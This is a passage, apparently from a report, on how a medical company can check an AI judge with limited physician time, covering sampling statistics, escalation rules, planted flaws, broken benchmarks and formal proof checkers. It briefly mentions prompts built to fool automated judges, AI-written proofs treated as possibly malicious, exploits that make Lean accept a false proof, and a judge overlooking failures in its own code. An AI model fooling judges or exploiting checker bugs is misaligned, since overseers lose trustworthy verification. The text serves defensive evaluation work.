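At least one AI model passed with some form of prompt on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found less favorable results for newer judges in a broader test. In *AltRA-Test*, they tested 18 models with a revised version on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when they used the best of five prompting methods for each combination. Some of that increase may be luck, since more attempts give more chances to pass.

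The revised test can be used even when different people label different items, as in 11 of the 20 datasets. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the AI passes if the test shows that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

Both tests use what the human labelers have in common as a substitute for the truth, without assuming that any one person is correct. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If all the physicians make the same mistake, a judge that shares it will do better on these tests than one that catches it.

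## Deciding where to spend scarce expert time

A physician who spends five minutes on each reply needs 25 hours to label 300 of them. The company may have no more physician time than that for a system that otherwise runs by itself. How it should use those hours depends on whether it wants to rule out a high failure rate, estimate an average, or keep individual bad replies from reaching patients.

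### What random spot checks can show

The simplest use of the time is a spot check, in which a person reviews a sample of verdicts that the judge has already given. Suppose a physician reads 300 replies drawn at random from those the judge passed, and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of the passed replies were bad, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or just under 5%.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* checks find no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

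If 1% of replies are bad, a sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366), so 100 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 3%. One failure in 300 checks raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the company would need 473 checks in total, with no more than one failure, to bring it back below 1%. To show that fewer than one reply in 10,000 is bad, it would need about 30,000 clean checks, or 2,500 hours of reading.

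This arithmetic holds only if the physician notices every bad reply. A physician who catches only 60% of them can report 300 clean checks when the true rate of bad replies is as high as 1.7%. People also tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen, so the company should mix in some replies that the judge rejected, without saying which ones they are.

### Two-stage sampling

A spot check that finds no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the average quality of the replies takes a different design, and Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert ratings it needs. The judge first rates every item. Experts then rate a random subsample, and the analyst uses their ratings to correct the judge's average, much as in prediction-powered inference. Because the investigator chooses each item's chance of expert review, and so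 knows it exactly, the estimate is less precise but still valid if the judge predicts the expert ratings badly.

To set the sample size, the investigator first works out *n*\*, the number of expert ratings the study would need without a judge. A pilot then gives *R*², the share of the variation in expert ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If the judge rates *N* items, Kim's variance equation gives the number of expert ratings as

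*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²).

A study that would need 200 expert ratings alone (*n*\*) needs only about 65 (*n*) if it also has 2,000 judge ratings and an *R*² of 0.7 (2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7)). More judge ratings would hardly help, because *n* can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. Prediction-powered inference has the same limit.

A pilot that overestimates *R*² leads to too few expert ratings. If the true *R*² in this example were 0.5, the 65 ratings would give only as much precision as about 126 ratings, not 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low *R*². Like the other corrections, the method treats expert ratings as the standard.

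Judges often predict experts much better on some kinds of item than on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, on a kappa scale. It makes sense to collect more expert ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has an *R*² of 0.8 on 500 items and 0.3 on another 500. The smallest design that matches 200 expert ratings uses 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Another valid design uses 195, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second.

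That comparison overstates the benefit, because the second design puts most of the effort where the judge is already good. Sampling both groups at the same rate would need about 101 ratings, so the best split saves only seven. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% over equal rates when the judge is very good on one group and very poor on the other, but barely 2% when the gap is moderate. These figures are calculated from assumed values of *R*², not from actual expert ratings.

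### Splitting 300 labels between easy and hard replies

The medical company can do the same calculation for its own replies. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 are easy for the judge and 2,000 are hard. The difference between the physician's verdict and the judge's has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the easy replies and 0.5 on the hard ones. If the judge is too lenient as often as too harsh, these figures mean that it disagrees with physicians on 4% of the easy replies and 25% of the hard ones.

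Proportional sampling gives the easy replies 240 of the 300 labels and the hard ones 60. The standard error of the corrected pass rate is then

√(0.8² × 0.2² / 240 + 0.2² × 0.5² / 60) = 0.0165, or 1.65 percentage points.

The best split, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. That product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the easy replies and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the hard ones, so the easy replies get 16/26 of the labels, or 185, and the hard ones get 115. The standard error falls to 0.0150. Proportional sampling would need about 364 labels to match it, so the better split saves 64 labels, or more than five hours of a physician's time.

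The gain depends on knowing the standard deviations. If the judge made many unexpected mistakes on the easy replies and their true standard deviation was 0.4, the split calculated as best would have a standard error of 0.0253, slightly worse than the 0.0244 from proportional sampling. The company could first label a small proportional sample, estimate both standard deviations from it, and then allocate the remaining labels.

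### Active sampling

The company can give each reply its own chance of review instead of sorting replies into two groups. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, introduced this method for estimates that combine human labels with a model's predictions. They prove that the best chance of review is proportional to the model's expected error on that item. Nobody knows that error beforehand, so they use the model's uncertainty. For a pass-or-fail judgment with probability *p* of a pass, they measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A reply with a 0.5 probability of passing is then 50 times as likely to reach a physician as one with a probability of 0.99.

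When a physician corrects the judge, the analyst divides the correction by the reply's chance of review, which keeps the average unbiased despite the uneven selection. A mistake found on a reply with a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times, since it stands for itself and about nine similar mistakes that nobody checked.

In tests on survey, census and protein data, active sampling needed roughly 70% to 85% fewer labels than estimation without a model. Compared with random sampling that used the same model, which is a fairer baseline, it needed about a quarter fewer labels on the survey and protein data and over 60% fewer on the census data. None of these tests used an AI judge.

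The method becomes unstable when the model is wrong but almost certain. If a reply has a one-in-1,000 chance of review and the physician finds a mistake in it, that mistake counts 1,000 times and moves the average for 10,000 replies by ten percentage points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based chances with a uniform chance, in equal parts by default when labels arrive one at a time. With 300 labels for 10,000 replies, every reply would have at least a 1.5% chance of review, and no single correction could move the average by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

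Later work has concentrated on this weakness. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) deals with models whose uncertainty is poorly estimated. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn each item's chance of human review from data instead of relying on the model's uncertainty. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, let the user check results as they arrive and stop once the estimate is precise enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. On votes from Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. Its guarantee requires every item to keep at least a fixed minimum chance of human review, but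 it does not require the AI judges to be accurate or their errors to be independent.

### How much to spend on each kind of rater

These methods start with a given number of labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also ask how many items the judge should rate and what share of them an expert should review, given the price of each. If every item has the same chance of review, the best rate is

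√[(judge's cost / expert's cost) × *D* / (*V* − *D*)],

where *V* is the variance of the expert's verdicts and *D* is the average squared difference between the expert and the judge. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *D* is simply the share on which they disagree.

Suppose a verdict costs one cent from the judge and $10 from a physician. The company's judge disagrees with physicians on about 18% of replies, so *D* is about 0.18, and physicians pass 62%, which makes *V* about 0.24. The best rate of physician review is then about 6%, or one reply in 17. If the judge disagreed on only 5%, the company should have physicians review about one in 60 and spend the savings on a larger set of replies. When *D* is nearly as large as *V*, the judge isn't worth using.

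In one test on Chatbot Arena, the method varied the review rate with the judge's uncertainty and needed about 40% of the budget that expert ratings alone would have required. The "expert" in that test was a stronger AI model, which may be easier for a weaker model to predict than a person is. Varying the rate was little better than a fixed rate when the items were about equally difficult or the judge's uncertainty poorly predicted its mistakes. The fixed rate still beat using the expert alone in every experiment, so a company that doesn't trust its judge's confidence can reasonably start with a fixed rate.

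### Escalating uncertain verdicts

To protect individual patients from bad replies, which a precise average does not do, the company can use an escalation rule. The rule accepts the judge's verdict when the judge's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the reply to a physician.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed how to choose the threshold for accepting verdicts so as to guarantee, with high probability, a limit on how often those verdicts disagree with people. They collect about 500 items with human labels, start with a very high threshold, and lower it in steps. At each step, they calculate a cautious upper limit on the disagreement rate, and they stop before this limit exceeds the target. With their settings, there is at least a 90% chance that the accepted verdicts will meet the target on new items of the same kind.

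On chatbot comparisons with a target of 85% agreement, the rule met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Taking GPT-4's own confidence at face value met it in one trial in 1,000. Jung and colleagues also used a better measure of confidence. They showed the model examples of how different people had judged other items and checked how much its verdicts agreed across those examples.

The guarantee covers only the verdicts the rule accepts, which were 63% of the items in that test. Jung and colleagues first escalate items to stronger AI models, then leave the remaining ones unjudged. With the same results on its 10,000 replies, the company would have about 3,700 left for physicians, who would need some 300 hours to read them. Many would be hard to settle, since people also agreed less often on the items the models left unjudged.

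More recent judges are better, but the number of escalations still depends heavily on the material. JEV, a model that returns a probability for each verdict and no text, costs a small fraction of what GPT-6 does. *JEV-as-a-Judge* passed JEV's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination escalated only 31% and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. On two new sets of harder pairs, it had to escalate 74% to match GPT-6. A threshold set on one kind of material may also fail on another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used a small first-stage judge with a threshold set on 78 unusually easy items. Too few of the harder test items were escalated, and accuracy fell 17 points short of the stronger judge's. The paper concludes that users need a few hundred labeled items from their own material.

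### Confident mistakes and the random-check floor

If only low-confidence verdicts are escalated to experts, the errors a judge makes confidently are missed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* measured the share of each judge's errors that came with a confidence of at least 0.9. On two benchmarks, it was 21% and 12% for JEV, 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule that escalated only verdicts below 0.9 would have missed most of Gemini's errors.

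Confidence was least useful on free-form answers with no reference answer, which is the medical company's situation if it has no rubric. Three judges agreed with the human labels on only 54% to 56% of 200 such answers, compared with 50% for guessing, yet their average confidence was 0.91 to 0.96. Some of the labels may be wrong, because a review of another part of the benchmark found many mistakes. Even so, JEV's confidence predicted its disagreements with the labels no better than chance.

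Asking another AI model rarely helps with these mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models judge the items on which JEV had made its most confident errors. The models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A second model of JEV's type did so 86.5% of the time. A physician might well catch such errors, but only if the items are selected for review using something other than the judge's confidence.

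Suppose the company's judge is wrong on 600 of the 10,000 replies, and 240 of those errors are among the 8,000 verdicts it gives with high confidence. Physicians could review all 2,000 uncertain verdicts and correct the other 360 errors without learning anything about the 240. If they instead check 100 confident verdicts chosen at random, they will find three errors on average, and the chance of finding none is under 5%. The company should therefore reserve a share of its checks for randomly chosen verdicts and not lower that share when the judge becomes more confident.

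Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build such a floor into an escalation rule. A person reviews every decision below the confidence threshold and a random share *γ* of those above it. When a random check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so people review more. When a review below the threshold finds an error, the threshold falls slightly. The share of all errors that escape review then differs from the target by at most

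(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / expected number of errors,

where *η* sets the size of the threshold's steps. This holds however misleading the confidence scores are.

With *η* at 0.05 and random checks on 5% of confident decisions, the margin is 40 divided by the number of errors. For 600 errors, that is about 7 percentage points, or 20 points if the company randomly checks only 1%. For 40 errors, the margin is 100 points, so the guarantee is worthless. Gibbs and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for when errors are few, which limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. Its margin is 0.4 points for 10,000 decisions and 5% random checks.

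In most of the experiments, the share of errors that escaped stayed close to the target. For two of the three versions, it ran slightly over on a set of responses to harmful requests, some of which came from prompts designed to fool automated judges. The method assumes the human reviewer is always right. It also controls errors by letting the number of reviews vary, so a company with exactly 25 hours could run out of time before meeting its target.

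### Allowing for severity

All these calculations give a wrong verdict on a cough the same weight as one on a heart attack. Suppose 200 of the company's 8,000 easy replies concern emergencies. The variance-based split would give them about five of the 300 labels. If the company treats errors there as ten times as serious and multiplies the group's standard deviation by ten, the emergencies get about 41 labels. Even if those 41 checks found no errors, they would only put the failure rate for emergencies below about 7%.

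The company could instead have physicians read all 200 emergency replies, which takes about 17 hours, and divide the remaining 100 labels among the rest. This raises the standard error of the overall pass rate from 1.5 to about 2.6 percentage points. For a system that advises patients, the loss of precision is probably worth it. In general, it is safer to first decide what failure rate would be unacceptable in each dangerous category, give that category enough checks to rule that rate out, and then allocate the remaining checks by variance.

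A single formula that includes severity can still leave the worst errors unreviewed. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers for review by the chance of an error, multiplied by how easily a reviewer could fix it and how much harm it would do, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone found nearly as many wrong answers, but only about 43 of them were fixable from the available evidence, compared with 102 under the new ranking. But the total severity of the errors left unreviewed was higher under the new ranking, because the most serious errors were hard to fix. It selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence.

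Park and colleagues assigned the severity and fixability scores themselves, so the experiment mainly shows how the ranking behaves under their assumptions. Their main measure also does not count the benefit of withholding a reply. A physician at the medical company can withhold a dangerous reply that they cannot fix, so fixability should count for little when the potential harm is great.

### Which human tasks to keep when hours run out

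Physicians write criteria, adjudicate disputes and label replies, and the company may not have enough of their time for all three. Writing the criteria should be the last task it cuts. A mistake in a criterion can affect all 10,000 verdicts, and extra labels won't reveal it if the physicians are following the same faulty wording. Writing criteria also takes few hours, and judges have done noticeably better with criteria from experts than with those from AI models.

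A small random set of labels comes next. The company can shrink this set and still get a useful estimate, because precision falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Going from 300 labels to 150 raises the standard error from 1.5 to about 2.1 points. Without any random labels, the company could not detect the judge's confident mistakes or notice that the judge had become worse.

Experts could reasonably put adjudication ahead of labeling, since the experts in Huang and colleagues' audits corrected many of their own mistakes. But adjudicators see only disputed replies, so adjudication cannot replace a random sample. When time is short, adjudicators can focus on disputes that involve serious harm and on those that keep recurring, where rewriting one unclear criterion may settle dozens of cases.

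A company with only ten hours of a physician's time might spend two on the criteria, seven on 84 random replies, and one on the most dangerous disputes. If the judge had passed all 84 replies and the physician found nothing wrong with them, the company could claim that fewer than about 3.5% of the replies the judge passes are failures.

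## Testing evaluators on tasks whose answers can be checked

Every label in these budgets is a physician's opinion, so the labels can't reveal a mistake that all the physicians make. The company can instead test its judge on tasks whose answers can be checked. If the judge does well, the company trusts it on similar tasks whose answers nobody can check. For example, a judge that catches errors in dose calculations might also catch bad advice about chest pain.

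When an evaluator is tested on tasks whose answers can be checked, the chain of evaluation ends in a known answer, a software test, a deliberately planted flaw, a later event or, in mathematics, a formal proof. The company can run thousands of such tests without a physician, but it still has to justify extending the results to tasks it can't check.

### Known answers and software tests

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) turns existing sets of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into a test for judges. Each item is a pair of responses, and the judge has to pick the one that is objectively correct. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

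Judges have become much better since then. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench in spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of the items and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.4 and 66.7% for GPT-4o. The best judges now make so few mistakes on JudgeBench that it is of little use for comparing them.

Computer code allows a similar test. Engineers ask the judge whether a program works, then run the program's tests and compare the results with the judge's answer. Pombal and colleagues used this method and found that GPT-5 was especially likely to overlook failures in its own code.

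### Planted flaws

Medical questions rarely have a single right answer, but the company can still test its judge by planting errors in good replies. If it plants one error in each of 50 replies and the judge finds 45 of them, the detection rate is 90%.

If a judge finds 45 of 50 planted flaws, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 78% to 97%. The lower end is the rate at which a judge would find 45 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would find 45 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the judge found 450 of 500, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 92%.

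A judge that rejected every reply would find all 50 flaws, so the company also needs to run the judge on the unaltered originals and count the false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this with scientific papers. AI reviewers read four versions of each paper, one clean and three with up to four planted errors each. The errors range from subtle to blatant.

The detection rate depends heavily on which flaws the testers plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. The best of the eleven systems then caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. This is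 worrying for medical replies, where a missing warning can do as much harm as a wrong dose.

One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 of the errors while making 704 comments on the ten papers, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is not known how many of the other comments were right. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a much smaller model found only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, the best result among the systems compared.

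A test that uses planted flaws may still rely on an AI judge to decide whether a reviewer found them. Litvak used one to match comments to errors and spot-checked a few cases. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used OpenAI's o3 to decide whether reviews had identified planted contradictions. In a check on one review system, o3 recognized only 86.8% of the successful finds, so detection rates measured this way are too low. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) avoided an AI judge by using a program to match findings to planted errors by line number and keywords. However, the program counted a reviewer's correct report of an error that was already in the document as a false alarm.

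The medical company could ask its judge to quote the faulty sentence and have a program check whether that sentence was the one altered. This works for a changed dose but not for a deleted warning, which leaves nothing to quote.

### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

The best direct comparison of planted and natural errors comes from software that turns questions into database queries. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds answers it scores as doubtful. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. The system withheld every answer containing one of the four kinds that fixed rules could detect, and 70% to 90% of those whose detection depended on an AI judge. But it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered correct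 answers, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold a naturally wrong answer than a correct one.

Planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones because they clash with the text around them. People who read 50 of the contradictions planted by Teo and colleagues found that 34% did not fit with the neighboring sentences. A natural mistake often does fit, because the author took it to be true and wrote the rest of the text to match. If the author is an AI model, a judge with similar training may make the same mistake.

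Planted errors may be made more realistic, at least in narrow tasks. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a program whose artificial errors included nearly all the mistakes that the models made naturally, but training on those errors did not teach the models to correct their own. Although the experiment concerned training, it gives some reason to doubt that realistic errors are enough for testing evaluators.

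The company should therefore add real mistakes that were discovered later, such as replies that led to complaints. Teo and colleagues likewise tested their reviewers on withdrawn papers. These examples are also biased, because they include only mistakes that somebody found.

### Forecasts that events have settled

Answers to old questions can leak into a model's training data. This can't happen with a forecast, because the answer doesn't exist when the forecaster gives a probability. If the question was clear, no evaluator can dispute the answer once the outcome is known.

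Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. As Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question that summer. The difference was far too small to rule out luck (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

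100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave that outcome a 50% chance, a bot team 0.26 points behind gave it 49.87%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind, equivalent to giving it about 41%.

Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so adding weaker evaluators made the panel much worse.

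A more disputed comparison is between AI models and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best models have probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus result, where people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

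Forecasts are a slow test, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was accurate. Checking whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time takes many questions. People also have to write the questions and decide how they resolved. In its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions.

### Errors in answer keys and test suites

Known answers and software tests also depend on human work, and people have found many errors in both. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote them, according to the research group Epoch AI.

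*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One required a value for the maximum number of cycles in a metal fatigue calculation, and the answer key accepted only ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. A judge that correctly approved the other answer would lose points.

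In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation, which does not affect scores. Models scored roughly 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected set, and GPT-5.2 rose from about 33% to 43%.

To help find the errors, the researchers had several frontier models attempt each question eight times and compared the models' answers with the key. Experts made the final decisions, but as with audit-then-score, a wrong answer in the key was less likely to be noticed if the models gave the same answer, so some of the rise in scores could be circular. HLE's makers also maintain a cleaned version called HLE-Rolling, which Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes as continually updated with feedback from experts and the community.

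SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, shows that tests can be just as fallible. In each task, a model must fix a reported problem in a real open-source project, and hidden tests are used to check whether the fix works. Three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set. Some tests rejected working solutions for lacking details that the task never mentioned, such as a function named exactly "get_annotation". Others checked for features that the description left out.

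OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

AI did much of the work in the second audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks by running code and inspecting files, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process classed 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the AI's analysis, and classed 249 as broken. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

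The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that check too little, compared with 4.1% in the AI-led review. These tests are particularly bad for validating a judge because they let incomplete fixes pass, so a careful judge that rejects such a fix will seem to be wrong.

AI can evidently help correct the answer keys and tests used to evaluate AI, but those corrections need the same safeguards as corrections to the physicians' labels.

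### Whether reliability transfers to tasks nobody can check

The company wants to know whether its judge recognizes good advice, and a score on mathematics or planted errors is only indirect evidence of that. It is reasonable to expect some transfer, because grading a proof and grading a medical reply both require careful reading, relevant knowledge and attention to contradictions. But developers can train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so judges may be unusually good at those. Many uncheckable tasks also require weighing one consideration against another, which a question with one right answer does not test.

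The results from Norman and colleagues suggest that transfer is real but unreliable. They also compared their 21 judges with experts' preferences on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top two on both benchmarks by kappa, but Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked third and 13th. Across all 21 judges, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.5. The judges' scores on MT-Bench were close together, so some of the differences in rank are probably noise.

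A judge's reliability can also change from one checkable task to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of JudgeBench. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), it checked GPT-5.5's answers to 513 HLE questions, and only 59% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. In mathematics, accepted answers were 49 points more likely to be correct than the others, so anyone who tested the checker only on mathematics would have badly overestimated its reliability. In engineering, accepted answers were 24 points less likely to be correct, though there were only 25 engineering questions and errors in HLE's answer key may have affected the results.

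In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which used open-ended tasks, an AI judge consistently gave AI-built financial models higher scores than human experts did. Giving the judge a detailed rubric raised its correlation with the experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62.

Splitting a broad judgment into smaller ones that resemble checkable tasks can also narrow the gap. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes that when nobody can evaluate a piece of work as a whole, judges decide only whether a specific, falsifiable claim holds. The medical company could ask whether a reply gives the correct maximum dose instead of whether it is good. However, a reply that makes only true claims can still leave out what the patient needed to know.

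### Judging first and learning the answer later

The company can test transfer directly with tasks that look like matters of opinion when the judge sees them but whose answers can be checked later. Suppose it selects 200 replies that tell patients whether their symptoms need urgent care. The judge and a physician separately record whether each reply's advice is right. After a month, the patients' medical records show who had a serious condition. The company can then compare the judge's accuracy on these replies with its accuracy on dose calculations and planted flaws. A large drop would mean that the judge deserves less trust than its results on the easier tests suggested.

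The same data can show whether the judge or the physician deserves more trust when they differ. Suppose they disagree on 40 replies, and the records support the judge on 26 and the physician on 14. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the company would need more cases before preferring the judge.

Metaculus tournaments already test people and bots this way, since both submit forecasts before anyone knows the answer. Researchers also use questions with known answers to study whether people can supervise work beyond their own expertise. They hide the answers until the supervisors have judged the work.

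Medical outcomes are harder to interpret than those of most forecasting questions. Sending a patient with chest pain to the hospital can be good advice even if the pain turns out to be harmless. Advice can also change the outcome, as when early treatment prevents the condition that the reply warned about. The company should decide in advance which findings would count for or against each reply, and a physician would have to help write those rules. It should also test the judge on replies that closely resemble those it can never check, because success at recognizing emergencies is weak evidence that the judge can grade advice on living with chronic pain.

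## Ending the chain in a small proof checker

If people can state a claim in a formal logic, a chain of evaluation can end in a proof that a small program checks step by step. Nobody then needs to trust the AI model that wrote the proof. A chain can also end in an answer key or patients' records, but answer keys contain mistakes, and someone has to interpret the records.

Suppose the medical company has an AI model write a program that calculates drug doses. The company wants to be sure the program never returns more than the maximum dose for a patient's weight. It could test the program on a million invented patients, but that would leave all other patients untested. It could instead ask the model to prove that the limit holds for every possible patient and run the proof through a checker.

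### How a program checks a proof

A formal proof is a list of statements in an artificial language, with a rule that justifies each one. This short proof derives R from three assumptions:

1. P (assumption)
2. If P, then Q (assumption)
3. If Q, then R (assumption)
4. Q (from 1 and 2)
5. R (from 3 and 4)

To check line 4, a program confirms that line 1 has the form "P" and line 2 has the form "if P, then Q". It does not need to know what P and Q mean. A proof with ten million lines takes longer to check, but no single line is harder. The check is the same whether a careful mathematician wrote the proof or an AI model kept guessing until something passed.

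AI models now write proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, compares two formal proofs. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

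### The trusted base

The part of Lean that checks proofs is called the kernel. It belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the result of a check to be reliable.

Most of a proof assistant lies outside the trusted base. Its users rely on tactics, which are programs that search for proof steps. Even a tactic full of bugs can be harmless, because the kernel rejects any bad step it produces. The user discussion *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* notes one exception in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. A user can corrupt the program's memory, and then nothing the kernel reports is reliable.

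The trusted base also includes more than the kernel. It includes the rules of the logic, the compiler that built the kernel, the runtime (which manages memory and other basics while the program runs), the operating system and the processor. Lean's developers now require a recent version of the library it uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results.

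Lean can also settle some claims by running compiled code and accepting the output. This saves time but gives the compiler a second way to cause errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for cutting up text that behaved differently when compiled than its definition in Lean's logic specified. The security firm used this mismatch to make Lean show check marks beside a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the kernel had no bug. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a bug in the Lean runtime used by a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. The company's dose calculator could fail in the same way.

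Ken Thompson showed how far this problem can go in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that logs users in. The compiler also recognizes its own source code, and when it compiles that code, it adds both tricks to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong, yet every new copy of the compiler will have the flaw. Reading a kernel's source code is therefore not enough to show that the running program is sound.

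### Two ways to build on a kernel

Proof assistants protect their kernels in two main ways. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes one of them, designed by Robin Milner, who created the programming language ML for this purpose. The language allows only the kernel to create objects of type "theorem". The kernel offers one function for each rule of the logic, such as a function that takes the theorems "P" and "if P, then Q" and returns the theorem "Q". Other code can call these functions in any order but has no other way to make a theorem. The program doesn't need to keep the proof once it has the theorem.

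Lean and Rocq instead store the whole proof, so another program, perhaps written by a different author in a different language, can check it. A system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, if it produces proofs that a small independent program can check. Storing whole proofs can take a lot of space. The exported file for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is 5.9 gigabytes.

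The difference matters most when a proof's author might cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones and recommends checking them with comparator, a tool that rechecks a submitted proof separately from the program that produced it.

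### The bug hunts of 2026

In March 2026, AI-assisted searches found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. One is enough to make a checker useless against a dishonest author, because anyone who can prove a falsehood, such as 0 = 1, can use it to prove any statement.

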